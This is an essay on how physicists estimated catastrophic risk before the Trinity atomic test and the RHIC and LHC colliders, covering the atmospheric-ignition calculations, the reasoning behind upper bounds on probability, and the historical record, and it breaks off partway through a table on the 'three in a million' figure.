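# Physicists' catastrophe estimates before the Trinity test and the big colliders, and what they imply for AI risk

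## The three cases and the kind of estimate they produced

Before the first atomic bomb test, in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, physicists asked whether their work might destroy the Earth. They asked again before the opening of two particle colliders, machines that smash beams of protons or atomic nuclei into each other: the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island, New York, in 2000, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva in 2008. Each time they judged the danger negligible or nonexistent, and the work went ahead. We can call what they produced a go-ahead assessment, meaning an estimate of catastrophic risk that people make before an activity starts and use to decide whether it may start.

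Such assessments are rare. *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, a survey of precedents by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists only five: the bomb, gene splicing in the 1970s, the heavy-ion collider, deliberate radio messages to other civilisations, and AI. According to the survey, AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating their risk and no theory of intelligence as solid as nuclear physics. The physicists had better theory and data than most people who face such a question, so their cases are a fair test of how much a risk assessment can establish before work goes ahead.

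### What they feared and what they concluded

In the second week of July 1942, according to HistoryNet, J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered theorists at Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, put the probability very low. The test, code-named Trinity, took place in July 1945. A year later Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the calculation in a classified report, which concluded that hot air always radiates energy away faster than fusion can supply it.

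RHIC collided gold nuclei and other particles from 2000 until February 2026. Its proposal had already prompted Piet Hut and Martin Rees to look into one feared catastrophe in 1983, but public alarm came only in the summer of 1999, and the laboratory's director, John Marburger, then asked four physicists to review the dangers. They took up three:

- a black hole that swallows ordinary matter
- vacuum decay, a hypothetical change of empty space to a lower-energy state, which would spread at nearly the speed of light
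- a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks that, in the feared case, converts the ordinary matter it touches

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues concluded that well-established physical laws firmly exclude all three scenarios they considered, and they saw no reason to delay the collider.

CERN, the European laboratory that runs the LHC, commissioned a safety study that appeared in 2003 and an update in 2008, the year the machine started. The fears were much the same, with more weight on microscopic black holes, hypothetical objects that a collider could make if gravity is strong at short distances. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) repeated the 2003 verdict that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat", but the reasons for it had changed. According to *Judicial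 Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal study, the 2003 group relied on black holes evaporating almost at once, while by 2008 CERN's physicists were also arguing that any that failed to evaporate would do no harm.

The three assessments produced different kinds of result. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller computed a safety factor, the energy lost by the hot air divided by the energy it gained from fusion. If the factor is above 1, the reaction dies out. The RHIC reviewers gave upper limits on a probability, ranging from 10⁻⁵ (one in a hundred thousand) down to 2×10⁻¹¹ for strangelets. Ellis and colleagues ruled out a catastrophe without giving a probability, and supported this conclusion with a count of natural collisions. The only figure from the three cases that looks like a direct estimate of the chance of catastrophe is "three in a million", which the novelist Pearl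 Buck attributed in a 1959 magazine article to Arthur Compton, head of the wartime Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. She wrote that Compton had told her he would have stopped the project if the chance were higher than that, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

### Chance and credence

It is unclear what Compton's figure could be a probability of. A physical chance belongs to the thing itself, whatever anyone believes about it. For example, a radium nucleus has a certain chance of decaying in the next year, which a physicist can measure by watching many nuclei. A credence is how strongly someone should believe a claim given their evidence. The billionth digit of pi is fixed, so no physical chance is involved, but someone who has not looked it up should have a credence of one in ten that it is a 7.

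Whether the air could ignite was a fixed fact, like the digit of pi. Nuclear physics determines whether a fireball of a given size and temperature can set off a spreading reaction in nitrogen, so the air would have behaved the same way in a thousand repeats of the Trinity shot. Bethe rejected Compton's figure for this reason in a 1976 remark quoted by AI Impacts: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

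Bethe was right about the physical chance of ignition, but people were still unsure of it. The abstract of the 1946 report, as transcribed in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, is worded cautiously: "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". Seidel's account of the 1942 meeting, *The Berkeley summer study*, reports that Teller's worry lingered until Trinity even though Bethe had shown on theoretical grounds that ignition could not happen.

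Two witnesses of the test had nearly opposite credences about whether the atmosphere would ignite. In Horgan's interview *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalls that he was completely certain the air would not burn and feared only that the initiator, which he had helped design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle. In an account quoted on the history blog Restricted Data, James Conant, a chemist and a senior administrator of the wartime research, saw a much longer flash than he had expected and thought for an instant that the atmosphere had ignited. Conant had not done Bethe's calculation and had just seen something that surprised him, so the gap between their credences is not absurd given the evidence each man had.

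A credence can also change when the underlying fact doesn't. Wiescher and Langanke point out that in 1945 nobody had measured the relevant cross-sections (a cross-section is an area that expresses how likely two nuclei are to react when they meet), so nobody could rule out ignition from the data. In the early 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure them, and fusion turned out to be less likely than Teller and his co-authors had assumed. The nitrogen had been just as harmless in 1945, but by 1953 a careful person had reason to be more confident of that.

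The collider figures mix the two notions. Whether the laws of physics allow dangerous strangelets is a fixed fact, so we can only have a credence about it. If they do, whether a particular collision produces one is a matter of chance. A full estimate would multiply the credence that dangerous strangelets are possible by the chance that a run of the machine makes one. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the main critique of the RHIC assessments, recognizes this when he says that the true risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct.

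### Upper bounds and best estimates

An upper bound is a number that the true probability is argued not to exceed. It is easy to mistake for an estimate because both are given as a single small number.

The bound on vacuum decay at RHIC is the simplest to follow. Suppose each collision of heavy nuclei has some unknown probability q of setting off the decay. Cosmic rays, the fast particles that stream through space, also collide with each other. Jaffe and colleagues, updating the work of Hut and Rees, estimated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions between iron nuclei have occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. If q were much larger than one in 10⁴⁷, decay would very probably have happened already, and we would not exist. RHIC was planned to produce about 2×10¹¹ collisions over ten years. Multiplying that number by one in 10⁴⁷ gives an upper limit of about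 2×10⁻³⁶ on the probability of decay during the whole run.

That arithmetic gives no reason to think the real probability is close to the upper bound. It could be 10⁻⁵⁰, or zero. Kent explains that such a bound comes from not observing something one would expect to observe if the risk were larger, and that the risk's actual value cannot be inferred from this absence. The bound falls as people collect more evidence of nothing happening, even if the risk itself has not changed.

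Bounds based on the same evidence can differ greatly depending on their assumptions. To bound the risk from strangelets at RHIC, Jaffe and colleagues used the survival of the Moon, which cosmic rays have struck for billions of years. If collisions between iron nuclei at fairly low energy are comparable enough to RHIC's, the bound is 2×10⁻¹¹. If only iron collisions at RHIC's own energies count, it is 10⁻⁵, half a million times weaker. If the collisions must also involve nuclei as heavy as gold, the bound is 1, which is no limit at all.

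Kent pointed out in a note he added in 2015 that the RHIC figures assume the expected number of dangerous strangelets made on the Moon over its lifetime is one. The Moon would then still have had about a 37 per cent chance (e⁻¹) of surviving, so its existence is no great surprise even if the risk is as high as the stated bound. A bound with 95 per cent confidence would have to allow an expected number of about three, which makes it about three times higher. That difference hardly matters beside a spread of half a million, but it shows that an "upper bound" depends on the level of confidence chosen.

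The RHIC review also contains a figure closer to an estimate. Using a model of how particles clump together after a collision, Jaffe and colleagues calculated a probability of about 2×10⁻³⁵ that the collider would produce one particular negatively charged strangelet, supposing it could exist, and they thought this was a generous overestimate. That is about thirty powers of ten below their weaker lunar bounds. The two figures don't contradict each other, but the model figure depends on an understanding of nuclear collisions that the lunar bound largely does without, so a reader who wants to rely on theory as little as possible is left with 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻³⁵.

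Kent advises anyone who has only an upper bound on the risk to suppose that the risk equals the bound, and to ask whether they would still go ahead. If they would not, the bound alone is not enough to justify the experiment. It may still help when combined with theoretical arguments, but Kent warns that the two are not independent, because the bounds also rely on theory.

### Expected loss

To ask whether one would go ahead at a given risk, one has to weigh the size of the harm as well as its probability. Expected loss does this by multiplying them. Besides the Moon, there was a second empirical argument about RHIC: Arnon Dar, Álvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz used the observed rate of exploding stars to cap the risk of a strangelet catastrophe at 2×10⁻⁸ over ten years. The world then held about six billion people. Kent multiplied:

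2×10⁻⁸ × 6,000,000,000 = 120 deaths

A risk of 2×10⁻⁸ is trivial for one person. Kent compares it to an American's risk of dying in a shark attack in a given year. Multiplied by the world's population, the risk is much more troubling because everyone would die in the same event.

The figure of 120 expected deaths is an upper bound, because it comes from multiplying an upper bound on the probability, 2×10⁻⁸, by the world's population. Kent accordingly writes that the expected deaths "will not exceed" 120. The AI Impacts survey reports the same result as 120 expected casualties, without "at most", which presents the upper bound as a forecast. De Rújula, who led CERN's safety panel, called it "absurd" to multiply such a bound by the world's population. He would have a point against anyone who took the 120 for a prediction, but Kent uses it to test whether the bound is reassuring enough by itself,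 and multiplying looks legitimate for that purpose.

### No failures to count

Most dangers don't require this much care with concepts, because there is a record of past failures. Engineers can estimate how often dams fail from the dams that have failed. A catastrophe that ends the world can happen only once, and it leaves nobody to record it. If a million planets each ran an experiment with a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the planet, about three would be destroyed. The inhabitants of the other planets would have no such catastrophe on record, just as they would if the experiment were perfectly safe.

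A good outcome does little to show that the estimate before it was sound. Trinity showed that a bomb of about 20 kilotons does not ignite the air, but not whether three in a million had been a sensible estimate beforehand. It also left the question open for larger weapons. Wiescher and Langanke note that the fear persisted through the later testing programme, as yields rose to many megatons and some tests moved under water.

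### The evidence and its weak points

With no failures to count, assessors and their critics have had to use other evidence. It is worth asking what each kind can show and what would make it wrong.

- Calculation can show that a feared process dies out under stated conditions, or that a machine cannot make the dangerous object at all. A bad input or an overlooked process would undo it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller themselves left open a "distant probability" that burning might spread through the air in some less simple way than they had assumed.
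- The cosmic-ray argument is the reasoning that nature has already run the experiment many times, because cosmic rays collide at similar or higher energies. It can cap a probability with fairly little theory. It goes wrong if natural collisions differ from the collider's in a way that matters, and they do differ in one respect: a cosmic ray that hits a body at rest throws its products out at high speed, while two beams meeting head-on can leave theirs almost standing still.
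- Old, dense stars would stop even the fast-moving black holes that might pass straight through the Earth, so their survival limits how quickly a trapped one could grow. Here the weak points are the estimate of how many black holes cosmic rays would have made inside such stars and the calculation of their growth.
- The Earth's own long survival is the fact people cite most readily. It is open to a selection effect, a distortion that arises because only survivors are there to look at the record.
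- Documents, recollections and court files can show what the people in charge knew and who checked their work. Files have gaps and memories drift; Buck's article with Compton's figure came out fourteen years after the test.

Any of the scientific arguments can also fail because the theory, model or calculation behind its estimate is wrong, which is called argument failure. In that case, it matters little how small the estimate was.

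## The calculations on igniting the atmosphere

*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (Los Alamos report LA-602), written in 1946 by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, stayed secret until the 1970s. It argues that burning can spread only if each new region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses as radiation. If the losses are larger at every temperature, the reaction dies out however hot the bomb makes the air.

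Posing the problem this way helped because most of the answer does not depend on the bomb's design. The three physicists could assume any air temperature they liked and ask whether the air would keep itself hot.

Nuclear physicists measure energy in MeV, or millions of electronvolts; the fission of one plutonium nucleus releases roughly 200 MeV. They also use MeV for temperature, and 1 MeV corresponds to about 12 billion degrees. They measure cross-sections in barns. One barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, roughly the area of a heavy nucleus seen face on.

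### Why nitrogen was the reaction to fear

Air is about four-fifths nitrogen. The usual nitrogen nucleus, nitrogen-14, has seven protons and seven neutrons. Wiescher and Langanke explain that it breaks up much more easily than the nucleus of oxygen-16. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, their protons and neutrons can rearrange into more tightly bound nuclei, which releases energy. Oxygen and argon nuclei are stable enough that their reactions would release little energy.

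Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse in several ways. The most important reaction produces a magnesium-24 nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), which together carry off 17.7 MeV. Fusion into a single silicon nucleus and a gamma ray would release more energy, but such reactions are rare, and the gamma ray would escape without heating the air. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore assumed that every fusion released 17.7 MeV, although some of the other reactions release less.

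They also checked some less obvious reactions. An explosion over the sea could throw up clouds of steam, adding hydrogen to the air, and hydrogen nuclei can react with nitrogen. They expected the cross-section for that reaction to be about 1 barn, less than they were already assuming for nitrogen on nitrogen. Particles released by fusion might also hit fresh nitrogen before they slowed down. In experiments with neutrons fired at nitrogen, the cross-section was only about an eighth of a barn even at its peaks. They argued that protons should behave much like neutrons, so these secondary reactions could not add much.

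Igniting the ocean was less of a worry. In his recollections for Web of Stories, an archive of recorded interviews, Teller calls that fear wrong. Seawater contains a few nuclei of heavy hydrogen (deuterium) that could fuse, but they are so far apart that the shock would disperse the energy before the reaction could become self-sustaining.

### How much energy fusion could supply

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had no measurements of nitrogen fusion, so they assumed that any two nuclei that touched would fuse. They used a cross-section of 2 barns, which is about the area within which two nitrogen nuclei touch (the geometric cross-section).

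Both nuclei carry a positive charge and repel each other, and they need a relative energy of about 8.6 MeV to get over this electrical barrier. Below that energy they can still fuse by quantum tunnelling, but the probability falls extremely fast as the energy drops. George Gamow worked out the theory in 1928, and he and Teller used it in the 1930s to calculate how stars burn. The 1946 report contains two versions of the calculation. In one, the cross-section falls off below the barrier as Gamow's theory requires, and in the other it stays at 2 barns at every energy, as if the barrier did not exist.

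With the constant cross-section, the energy gain is simple to work out:

gain per nucleus per second = ½ × N × σ × v × 17.7 MeV

N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, 4×10¹⁹. The cross-section σ is 2×10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, and v is the average speed at which two nuclei approach each other. The formula has a factor of one half because each fusion uses up two nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, v is about 1.9×10⁹ centimetres per second, so an average nucleus would last about 7 microseconds before fusing. The gain is about 1.3 million MeV per second for each nitrogen nucleus.

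### How hot air loses energy

Fusion energy first appears as the motion of the new particles. They pass most of it to other nuclei, because particles exchange energy best with others of similar mass, so the nuclei quickly reach a common temperature. The nuclei also collide with free electrons. An electron is about 25,000 times lighter than a nitrogen nucleus and takes only a little energy from each collision, so the electrons stay much cooler.

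The electrons then lose the energy they have gained. As they swerve past nuclei, they give off X-rays, a process called bremsstrahlung (German for "braking radiation"). Air is very transparent to these X-rays, so they leave the heated region and the reaction loses their energy.

To calculate the rate of energy loss, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller fixed a temperature for the nuclei and looked for the electron temperature at which the electrons would radiate energy as fast as the nuclei supplied it. The theory of bremsstrahlung gives the rate of loss at that electron temperature.

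Hot nitrogen loses energy to radiation quickly because its nuclei are highly charged. The radiation from a passing electron grows with the square of the nucleus's charge, so an electron radiates 49 times as much passing nitrogen as passing hydrogen. Each nitrogen nucleus also comes with seven electrons that radiate.

Many scientists wrote to Bethe to ask why the Sun keeps burning although it radiates too. He answered in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Bethe 1946), five months before the secret report, that the Sun is so large, and its temperature changes so gradually from centre to surface, that radiation takes a very long time to escape. A bomb heats a small volume, from which radiation escapes quickly.

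A large enough burning region might trap its own radiation, as a star does. The 1946 report covers this case, and I think this is the strongest step in the argument. Trapped radiation has to be heated along with the matter, and at high temperatures it absorbs far more energy than the matter does. Batzel, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, quantified this in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (1975). He calculated that if all the nitrogen in a volume of air burned, and matter and radiation came to the same temperature, that temperature would be less than 0.0015 MeV. More than 99 per cent of the energy would be in the radiation. Since the energy of trapped radiation rises with the fourth power of its temperature, reaching 10 MeV would take about 10¹⁵ times more energy than the nitrogen contains.

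This step doesn't depend on the unmeasured cross-section, because the energy would be far too little no matter how readily nitrogen fused. It leaves only one dangerous case, in which the nuclei are very hot and the radiation escapes before it can reach the same temperature. The comparison of gain with loss applies to that case.

### The safety factor

At low temperatures, the energy lost to radiation far exceeds the energy gained from fusion, because nuclei rarely fuse. As the temperature rises, more nuclei get through the barrier and the gain climbs faster than the loss, so the safety factor falls. Once most collisions have enough energy to clear the barrier, the gain grows only with the square root of the temperature and no longer catches up with the loss. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, quotes the 1946 abstract, which gives the safety factor's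 lowest value as "about 1.6 just beyond a 10-MeV temperature". The three called the fall in the safety factor the disquieting feature of their result.

By the figures above, air at 10 MeV would gain about 1.3 million MeV per second per nucleus and lose about 2.1 million, a safety factor of only about 1.6. The gain is proportional to the cross-section, so a cross-section of 3.2 barns instead of the assumed 2 would have reduced the factor to 1. If nuclei fused half as often as assumed, the factor would be 3.2.

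In his public article, however, Bethe wrote that the most probable reactions he knew of would fail to make up for the radiation loss by a factor of at least 10²⁶. The two numbers are so far apart because they are for different temperatures. Bethe considered 20 million degrees, the temperature at the centre of an ordinary star. He estimated that air near an atomic bomb reaches only about a million degrees, because the bomb also has to heat its own casing, firing mechanism and other inert parts. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller looked for the worst possible temperature, and found it at more than 100 billion degrees.

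So the figure of 1.6 describes air about 100,000 times hotter than the air near a 1946 bomb, and it isn't the probability of a disaster. To estimate that probability, one would have to judge how likely it was both that the inputs were wrong by more than a factor of 1.6 in the dangerous direction and that something could heat enough air to 10 MeV.

### How much air a bomb would have to heat

Air heated to 10 MeV could sustain fusion only if the hot region were large enough to stop the fusion products, which would otherwise escape with their energy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller estimated that an alpha particle from nitrogen fusion would travel about 57 metres through such hot air before giving up its energy, so they considered a sphere of that radius.

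A sphere of air 57 metres in radius contains about 4×10³¹ nuclei. Bringing them to 10 MeV takes at least 5×10³² MeV, and the electrons need a further share. In more familiar terms:

- 5×10³² MeV is about 8×10¹⁹ joules.
- A megaton of TNT is about 4.2×10¹⁵ joules, so the sphere needs about 19,000 megatons.
- Trinity released about 20 kilotons, so this is roughly a million Trinity bombs.

All of that energy would have to go into the sphere. According to the 1946 report, at most about 1 per cent of a fission bomb's energy could heat the air in this way, which raises the requirement to about 100 million Trinity bombs. That rules out ignition by fission weapons even without the safety factor.

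The safety margin was smaller for another reaction, in which two nitrogen nuclei turn into one carbon and one oxygen nucleus. These are heavier and more highly charged than an alpha particle and stop much sooner, so a 7-metre sphere would hold them. Its volume, and therefore the energy needed to heat it, is smaller by a factor of (57/7)³, or about 540, which reduces the 19,000 megatons to about 35.

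Thirty-five megatons was far beyond any bomb that existed in 1946, but Teller was already planning a hydrogen bomb, which has no obvious upper limit on its size. The Soviet Union exploded one of 50 megatons in 1961. A hydrogen bomb's burning fuel also loses less energy as radiation, because deuterium nuclei have a charge of only one, so it could pass more energy to the nuclei of the air.

The carbon and oxygen reaction releases less energy than the one that makes magnesium, so its safety factor is higher than 1.6. Still, now that a hydrogen bomb seemed possible, the physicists could no longer assume that nobody would ever be able to heat enough air. According to the abstract, the bomb would have to be larger than 1,000 cubic metres, a figure a little below the volume of the 7-metre sphere. The abstract then describes another source of loss.

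### Compton scattering as the further brake

That source was the scattering of X-rays by hot electrons. In the Compton effect, an X-ray hits an electron at rest and gives it some energy. When the electron is hot, the X-ray usually gains energy instead. Each such collision transfers energy from the electrons, and so indirectly from the nuclei, to the radiation.

The effect of Compton scattering depends on the size of the hot region. In ordinary air, an X-ray travels roughly 40 metres between collisions with electrons, and more energetic X-rays go further. Most X-rays would therefore escape a 7-metre sphere without a collision, and Compton scattering would do little to stop the reaction from starting. But as the reaction spread, the burning region would grow. Once it was much more than 40 metres across, X-rays would collide with electrons repeatedly on their way out, carrying off more energy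 each time.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller treated the edge of such a region as a flat wave of burning moving through the air. They concluded that energy loss from Compton scattering would put the reaction out after the wave had crossed a distance that was small compared with the depth of the atmosphere. The argument against ignition by a hydrogen bomb therefore rests on this loss, because it would grow with the burning region even if a very large bomb heated the necessary sphere and radiation losses at that size had been overestimated.

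### What they measured and what they assumed

Because they knew so little about some of these processes, the three adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable". The inputs can be checked to see how far they followed it.

| Input | Where it came from in 1946 | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per fusion, 17.7 MeV | Known nuclear masses, using the most productive outcome that can heat the air | Overstates the danger |
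| Nitrogen cross-section, 2 barns | Assumed from the size of the nucleus | Overstates the danger |
| Fall in cross-section below the barrier | Gamow's theory; left out in one version | Leaving it out overstates the danger |
| Secondary reactions caused by neutrons | Laboratory measurements | Small |
| Reactions of protons with nitrogen | Assumed by analogy with neutrons | Small if the analogy holds |
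| Distance the fusion products travel | Assumed to be zero when comparing gain with loss | Overstates the danger |
| Expansion and cooling of the hot air | Left out | Overstates the danger |
| X-rays from electrons | Electromagnetic theory, with some experimental support | No deliberate exaggeration |

The experimental support in the last row came partly from the University of Notre Dame. According to Wiescher, physicists there secretly ran an accelerator for the Manhattan Project and studied how electrons and radiation interact with matter, and their results confirmed Arthur Compton's estimates of the energy losses.

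Almost every guess about the energy gain errs towards ignition. The estimate of the energy loss does not, but the loss was the part physicists understood best. The safety factor of 1.6 is much more reassuring than it sounds, because it comes from pessimistic inputs at the worst-case temperature. It would be worrying if it came from realistic inputs at a temperature that a bomb might reach.

Doubling a cross-section allows for uncertainty in its value, but doesn't protect against a process that nobody has thought of or a wrong assumption in the method. For example, the calculation assumes that nuclei share their energy and settle at a common temperature before most of them react. If a few very fast particles could start new reactions before they slowed down, comparing average gains with average losses might miss this effect.

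Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called a chain reaction in air impossible at the end of their abstract, but they were less certain on the last page of the report. They left open some "less simple mode of burning" and warned that even a reaction which stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through its shock and the radioactive contamination of the atmosphere. This is plausible, because fusing all the nitrogen within 300 metres of a bomb would release about 1.5 million megatons, so even a partial burn could be enormous. They asked for more work because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations".

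### What later measurements showed

The physicist Alexander Zucker supplied the missing measurements using the Oak Ridge accelerator, which began operating in 1952. He later said that, for security reasons, nobody had told him and his colleagues directly what the data were for. Wiescher writes that the results confirmed Teller's estimates. He treats the 2 barns as an upper limit, and on that reading his claim is consistent with the lower fusion probability that he and Langanke report.

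More precise measurements followed in the 1970s. Batzel cites work published in 1974 which found that near the electrical barrier the cross-section falls off with energy as Gamow's theory predicts. In 1976 Switkowski and colleagues published measurements at low energies in *Nuclear Physics A*, and the cross-section now seems unlikely to exceed 1 barn at any energy. If so, the lowest safety factor is at least 3.2 rather than 1.6, before counting Compton scattering and the other effects that the 1946 calculation left out.

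Stars offer a rough check on the same point, because they contain nitrogen at high temperatures and have had billions of years for it to react. Bethe argued in 1946 that if the common elements of air and water could react readily at temperatures up to 20 million degrees, stars would have used them up or would shine much more brightly. He regarded this only as supplementary evidence, because estimates of the temperature inside a star come from theory. The evidence also doesn't directly apply to 10 MeV, which is thousands of times hotter.

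### The recalculation of 1975

H. C. Dudley, a radiation physicist, raised the question again in November 1975 in "The Ultimate Catastrophe," an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. According to Inside Science, he imagined a chain reaction that burned the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans and melted the planet to its core. Batzel's letter was Livermore's reply to a government inquiry about the article. Wiescher and Langanke say that the 1946 report was declassified in 1979, but the letter already lists it as declassified in February 1973, so the earlier date must be right.

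Livermore reran the problem on computers, again with inputs chosen to favour ignition. It set the nitrogen cross-section at five times the geometric value above the barrier and at 1 barn far below it, where the true value is practically zero. For the other reactions, it used cross-sections ten to a thousand times larger than the measured ones. It then simulated a 375-megaton explosion lasting a small fraction of a microsecond, from a device lighter for its power than Livermore thought anyone could build. In the simulation, the air near the bomb cooled quickly by radiation, and the reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the energy of the explosion.

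The physicist J. R. McNally had proposed the most specific version of the old worry about a more complicated kind of burning. He suggested that fast particles might keep a chain going by reacting with nitrogen and oxygen nuclei, one after another, without the air ever reaching a uniform temperature. Measurements put the cross-sections for two of the steps in his chain at no more than a quarter of a barn, which Batzel said was more than ten times too low to sustain the chain. Livermore also ran calculations that did not assume the particles shared a temperature. These showed no growing chain either, and the material always cooled rapidly.

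The conclusion comes from a weapons laboratory vouching for the safety of weapons, and Teller, who co-wrote the original calculation, was closely tied to that laboratory, Livermore. I don't think this weakens the conclusion much, because the most important new evidence, the measured cross-sections, came from experiments in the open literature that anyone could repeat. With those measurements, the 1946 argument holds more easily than before.

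### What ignition would require

The calculations of 1946 and 1975 addressed whether a bomb could ignite the air. In *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves in plane atmospheres* (1979), Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Livermore examined what conditions an atmosphere or ocean would have to meet for a nuclear burn to travel through it indefinitely. They considered two kinds of burning, one in which the matter and radiation are at similar temperatures and another in which the matter is much hotter, both of which the 1946 report had covered more briefly. They concluded that neither the Earth's air nor its oceans could sustain such a burn under any circumstances.

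Weaver and Wood did find that an ocean could sustain a nuclear detonation if it had about one deuterium atom for every 300 hydrogen atoms, roughly twenty times the actual proportion of one in 6,000. Even then, setting it off would take about 20 million megatons, 400,000 times the energy of the largest bomb ever exploded. They called this energy "fantastic". It is out of reach for weapons, but the asteroid impact that killed off the dinosaurs is thought to have released several times more.

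Batzel had earlier reported, in 1975, that in Livermore's computer runs a burn failed to spread by a large margin even in a sea of pure heavy water, in which all the hydrogen is deuterium. Yet Weaver and Wood's ocean had far less deuterium and would burn. The most likely explanation is the size of the trigger, since the only one Batzel describes for the sea was 500 megatons, 40,000 times smaller than theirs. A condition that any burn must meet covers every trigger, as long as the physicists have included every reaction that matters, whereas a simulation that shows no burn covers only the triggers tried.

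## What records and recollections say about clearing the Trinity test

LA-602 is dated 14 August 1946, almost thirteen months after Trinity. By then the United States had exploded five atomic bombs: one at Trinity, two over Japan, and two in the Crossroads tests at Bikini Atoll in July 1946. Nobody can have relied on the finished report to clear any of them. Popular accounts often get the order wrong. Hot Air's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019), for example, has Teller and Konopinski announcing their findings, under the 1946 report's title, six months before the test.

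The information available to the people in charge in July 1945 is harder to establish. The evidence ranges from a note that one witness reportedly made the next day to interviews that physicists gave thirty to fifty years later, when some were tired of the question. The early documents deserve more weight, but there are few.

### What the physicists did before the test

Bethe gave Horgan a first-hand account of the Berkeley discussion in a 1991 interview. The theorists were already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, and they expected the heat of a fission bomb to set off a large vessel of deuterium. Teller then asked why the nitrogen in the air wouldn't react too. Oppenheimer called it a terrible possibility and went to see Compton, his superior. Meanwhile, Bethe worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other and react, and found it "incredibly unlikely". He remembered convincing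 Teller quickly, and Oppenheimer when he returned.

The physicists later learned that a fission bomb has great difficulty igniting even liquid deuterium, so the idea that had prompted Teller's question was too optimistic. Alex Wellerstein, the historian who writes Restricted Data, treats this difficulty as an answer in itself, because if weapon designers struggle to start a small fusion reaction on purpose, a bomb is very unlikely to start one in the whole atmosphere by accident.

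Compton described Oppenheimer's visit in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, but later writers disagree about when it happened. Wiescher and Langanke write that Oppenheimer took the train from Berkeley in the summer of 1942, and that the two men then drove to Compton's holiday home on a lake in Michigan. In the Nautilus article *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the science writer Philip Ball says Oppenheimer came from Los Alamos in July 1943. The earlier date is more likely because it fits Bethe's memory of doing his first calculation while Oppenheimer was away. The date matters a little, since a 1943 trip would mean Oppenheimer was still alarmed a year after Bethe had reassured him.

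According to Wiescher and Langanke's summary of Compton's account, the two men concluded that more experiments were needed to confirm that the air was safe. Nobody did those experiments before Trinity, so the physicists cleared the test on theory alone.

It is also unclear how much theoretical work was done before the test. Bethe told Horgan that Teller put Konopinski, "a very good calculator", on the problem at Los Alamos, and that Konopinski and a colleague wrote "one or two very good papers". One of these may be an unpublished 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller. Wellerstein has seen only references to that report. They give its number as LA-001, which he finds suspiciously close to LA-1, the number of the laboratory's introductory lectures. He thinks the argument before Trinity was probably similar to the 1946 one but cannot confirm it.

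A letter that Teller wrote to Fermi on 31 October 1945, fifteen weeks after the test, is better evidence that a calculation existed beforehand. Answering likely questions about the hydrogen bomb, Teller wrote that the risks of ignition had been greater at Trinity, because "our conclusions were based at that time on longer extrapolations from known facts". Fermi had been at the test, so Teller is unlikely to have reminded him of conclusions that nobody had reached.

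The letter is evidence against a claim Jason Matheny made when he was director of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. He said that physicists did not do the calculations showing why ignition was impossible until after Trinity. The written demonstration available today does date from after the test, but physicists did some of the work before it.

The mathematician Richard Hamming, who was outside the small group of theorists, also recalled a calculation. In *Mathematics on a Distant Planet* (1998), he wrote that a physicist had asked him to check it. When Hamming questioned the physics, the physicist said he wanted the arithmetic checked, and left. Hamming paced the corridor, appalled that he was helping to risk all known life without understanding an essential part of the problem. A friend told him not to worry, because "no one will ever blame you". The article appeared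 after Hamming's death and, as Davis (1998) notes in *Richard Hamming*, grew out of a lunch talk he gave in February 1997, so the dialogue was probably polished in retelling. If the story is right in outline, though, his check did not cover the physical assumptions, where a serious mistake was most likely.

### The "three in a million" figure

Buck's article, "The bomb – the end of the world?", appeared in 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science reprints the passage that contains the figure. Buck attributes the limit of three in a million to Compton, but she states the result without attributing it to anyone: "Calculation proved the figures slightly less -- and the project continued."

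The figure is therefore a threshold, and it is hard to see what calculation could have produced a probability "slightly less" than it. Bethe's work and the 1946 report give ratios of energy lost to energy gained. To get a probability from these ratios, a physicist would have had to judge how likely each input was to be wrong, and by how much. Neither Wiescher and Langanke nor Wellerstein mentions a wartime document in which a physicist did this.

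Ball points out in Nautilus that many of the quotations in Buck's article repeat Compton's memoir almost word for word, and he wonders how much of the interview took place. The figure also comes from Buck's article, so it is best read as her paraphrase of a limit that Compton may have stated.

Dudley took up the figure in 1975, and by then its meaning had begun to shift.

| Year | Writer | What the number refers to |
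|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Buck | A limit set by Compton, about 3 in 1,000,000, with a calculated chance "slightly less" |
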